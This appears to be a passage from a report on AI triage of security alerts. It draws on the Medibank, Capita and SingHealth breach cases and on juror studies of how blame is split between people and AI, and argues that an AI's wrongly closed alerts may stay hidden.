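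No court has ruled on these allegations. Medibank says in its *Financial results for year ended 30 June 2026* (2026) that it is defending the case and has set aside no money for a penalty because it can't estimate the result. The court had ordered mediation by 30 September 2026. Medibank is also defending class actions by customers and shareholders. *Medibank data-breach trial in Australia set for October 2027* (Maguire, 2026) reports that a judge has scheduled at least four weeks for a class-action trial.

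The penalty is almost impossible to predict. The maximum is A$2.22 million per contravention, and the OAIC argues in the alternative that there were either one or two contraventions or one for each of 9.7 million people. The second count would put the maximum at more than A$21 trillion, which no court would impose. The A$5.8 million penalty against Australian Clinical Labs is a more realistic guide, although that company admitted its breaches and fewer people were affected. Gadens' *Federal Court confirms $5.8m penalty against Australian Clinical Labs over data breach* notes that the OAIC had alleged a failure to monitor security alerts in that case too.

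In the Medibank litigation, the company tried to keep outside reports on the attack confidential as legal advice. According to Medibank's *2022 cybercrime event* notice, the Federal Court accepted this for some documents but not for the reports by Deloitte, a consulting firm. Medibank's *Media releases* page reports that a higher court refused the company permission to appeal. The rules differ between countries, but investigators should assume that customers' lawyers may one day read their report, which is a good reason to keep facts separate from guesses about who was to blame.

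### What carries over to AI verdicts

AI triage would probably have prevented the delay at Capita, since an agent can start on an alert within minutes. It wouldn't have helped if the agent had closed the alert or escalated it to the same overloaded analyst.

The ICO's reasoning about Capita is easier to apply to AI-triaged alerts. Capita had months of figures showing that its SOC missed its own target, and the ICO treated them as evidence of a failure by the organization. A company would be in a similar position if it found that its reviewers caught only 22% of planted errors and kept relying on their sign-off. A company without such figures could still be criticized, because the ICO also compared Capita with other providers and with published security standards. It would also have less evidence of its efforts. So although its lawyers might prefer not to measure, a company would do better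 to set a target it can meet and respond quickly when it misses.

The SingHealth breach suggests that detecting an attack achieves little if the person who receives the warning is reluctant to pass it on. An AI agent could escalate the right alert, and a manager could still hesitate to wake the chief executive. The company should therefore write down in advance which findings analysts must report immediately, and let them do so without their manager's approval.

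### How people assign blame when a person and an AI disagree

Experiments give some idea of how outsiders might judge an analyst. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues asked about 1,300 US adults to act as jurors. Each read about a patient suing a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer. The table gives the share who sided with the patient:

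| What the AI did | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Found the problem that the radiologist missed | 73% | 79% |
| Missed the problem too | 50% | 64% |
| No AI involved | 56% | 65% |

Radiologists who missed something the AI had found fared much worse than those whose AI had also missed it. Having an AI that made the same mistake gave radiologists little protection compared with having no AI, since the differences were small and could be due to chance.

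In a SOC, the first row corresponds to an analyst who rejects a correct escalation, and the second resembles an analyst who signs off on a wrong closure. If managers and courts react as these jurors did, wrongly contradicting the AI would harm an analyst's career more than wrongly agreeing with it. Analysts would then have reason to confirm escalations they doubt, even though most escalations are harmless.

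In the study's brain bleed case, jurors who learned how often the AI was wrong were noticeably less likely to blame the radiologist. A company could therefore record the AI's measured error rates next to each decision. An investigator who sees that 52 of every 53 escalations are false alarms will probably judge a wrong rejection less harshly.

Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) found a similar advantage in agreeing with an AI. They asked 2,000 US adults about a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. When the AI had recommended standard care, people judged the doctor more favorably for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it had recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice did not give the doctor a comparable advantage.

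*Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020) comes closer to the case of an analyst who signs off on an AI's wrong decision to close an alert, because it covers mistakes made by both the person and the machine. It described crashes in which a human and a computer shared control and either could have prevented the accident. When only one of them made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one. When both did, people put less blame on the machine, as Elish would predict.

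The participants were all members of the public reading short invented stories, and none had to live with the consequences of their judgments. A security chief who deals with false alarms every day may judge an analyst differently. The results are best used as a warning that an inquiry should distrust its first reactions until it has replayed the alert.

### Why AI-dismissed intrusions may stay hidden

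The intrusions at SingHealth, Capita and Medibank became public because data was stolen. Even when a theft becomes public, outsiders may not be able to tell whether an AI dismissed the first warning.

Official wording often leaves open who or what missed an alert. The OAIC alleges that Medibank's alerts were "not appropriately triaged or escalated", which could describe a person ignoring an email, a rule filtering out the alert or an AI closing it. Published documents can also omit relevant details. The ICO blacked out parts of its notice, including several findings from a report on Capita's SOC.

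A company may not know that its AI wrongly closed an alert, because closed alerts rarely get a second look. Medibank discovered its data theft more than 50 days after the first alerts. On that timeline, a company that keeps closure records for 30 days would lose the evidence of the AI's mistake before it discovered the theft. Even when companies find such cases, confidential settlements and contracts that forbid customers to publish performance data can keep the cases hidden.

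Human sign-off is another reason public cases could be scarce. When an analyst has approved the AI's verdict, the record shows a human decision, and the company may report the case as human error. The more closures analysts approve without checking, the more of the AI's mistakes would be classed as human error. A shortage of public cases would therefore be weak evidence that AI rarely dismisses real attacks. Samples of closed alerts, like those at Sophos, are better evidence than news reports.

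Breach reports would be more useful if they stated whether software or a person first decided to close each alert that came before the theft, whether anyone signed off on that decision, and how long that person spent on the alert.
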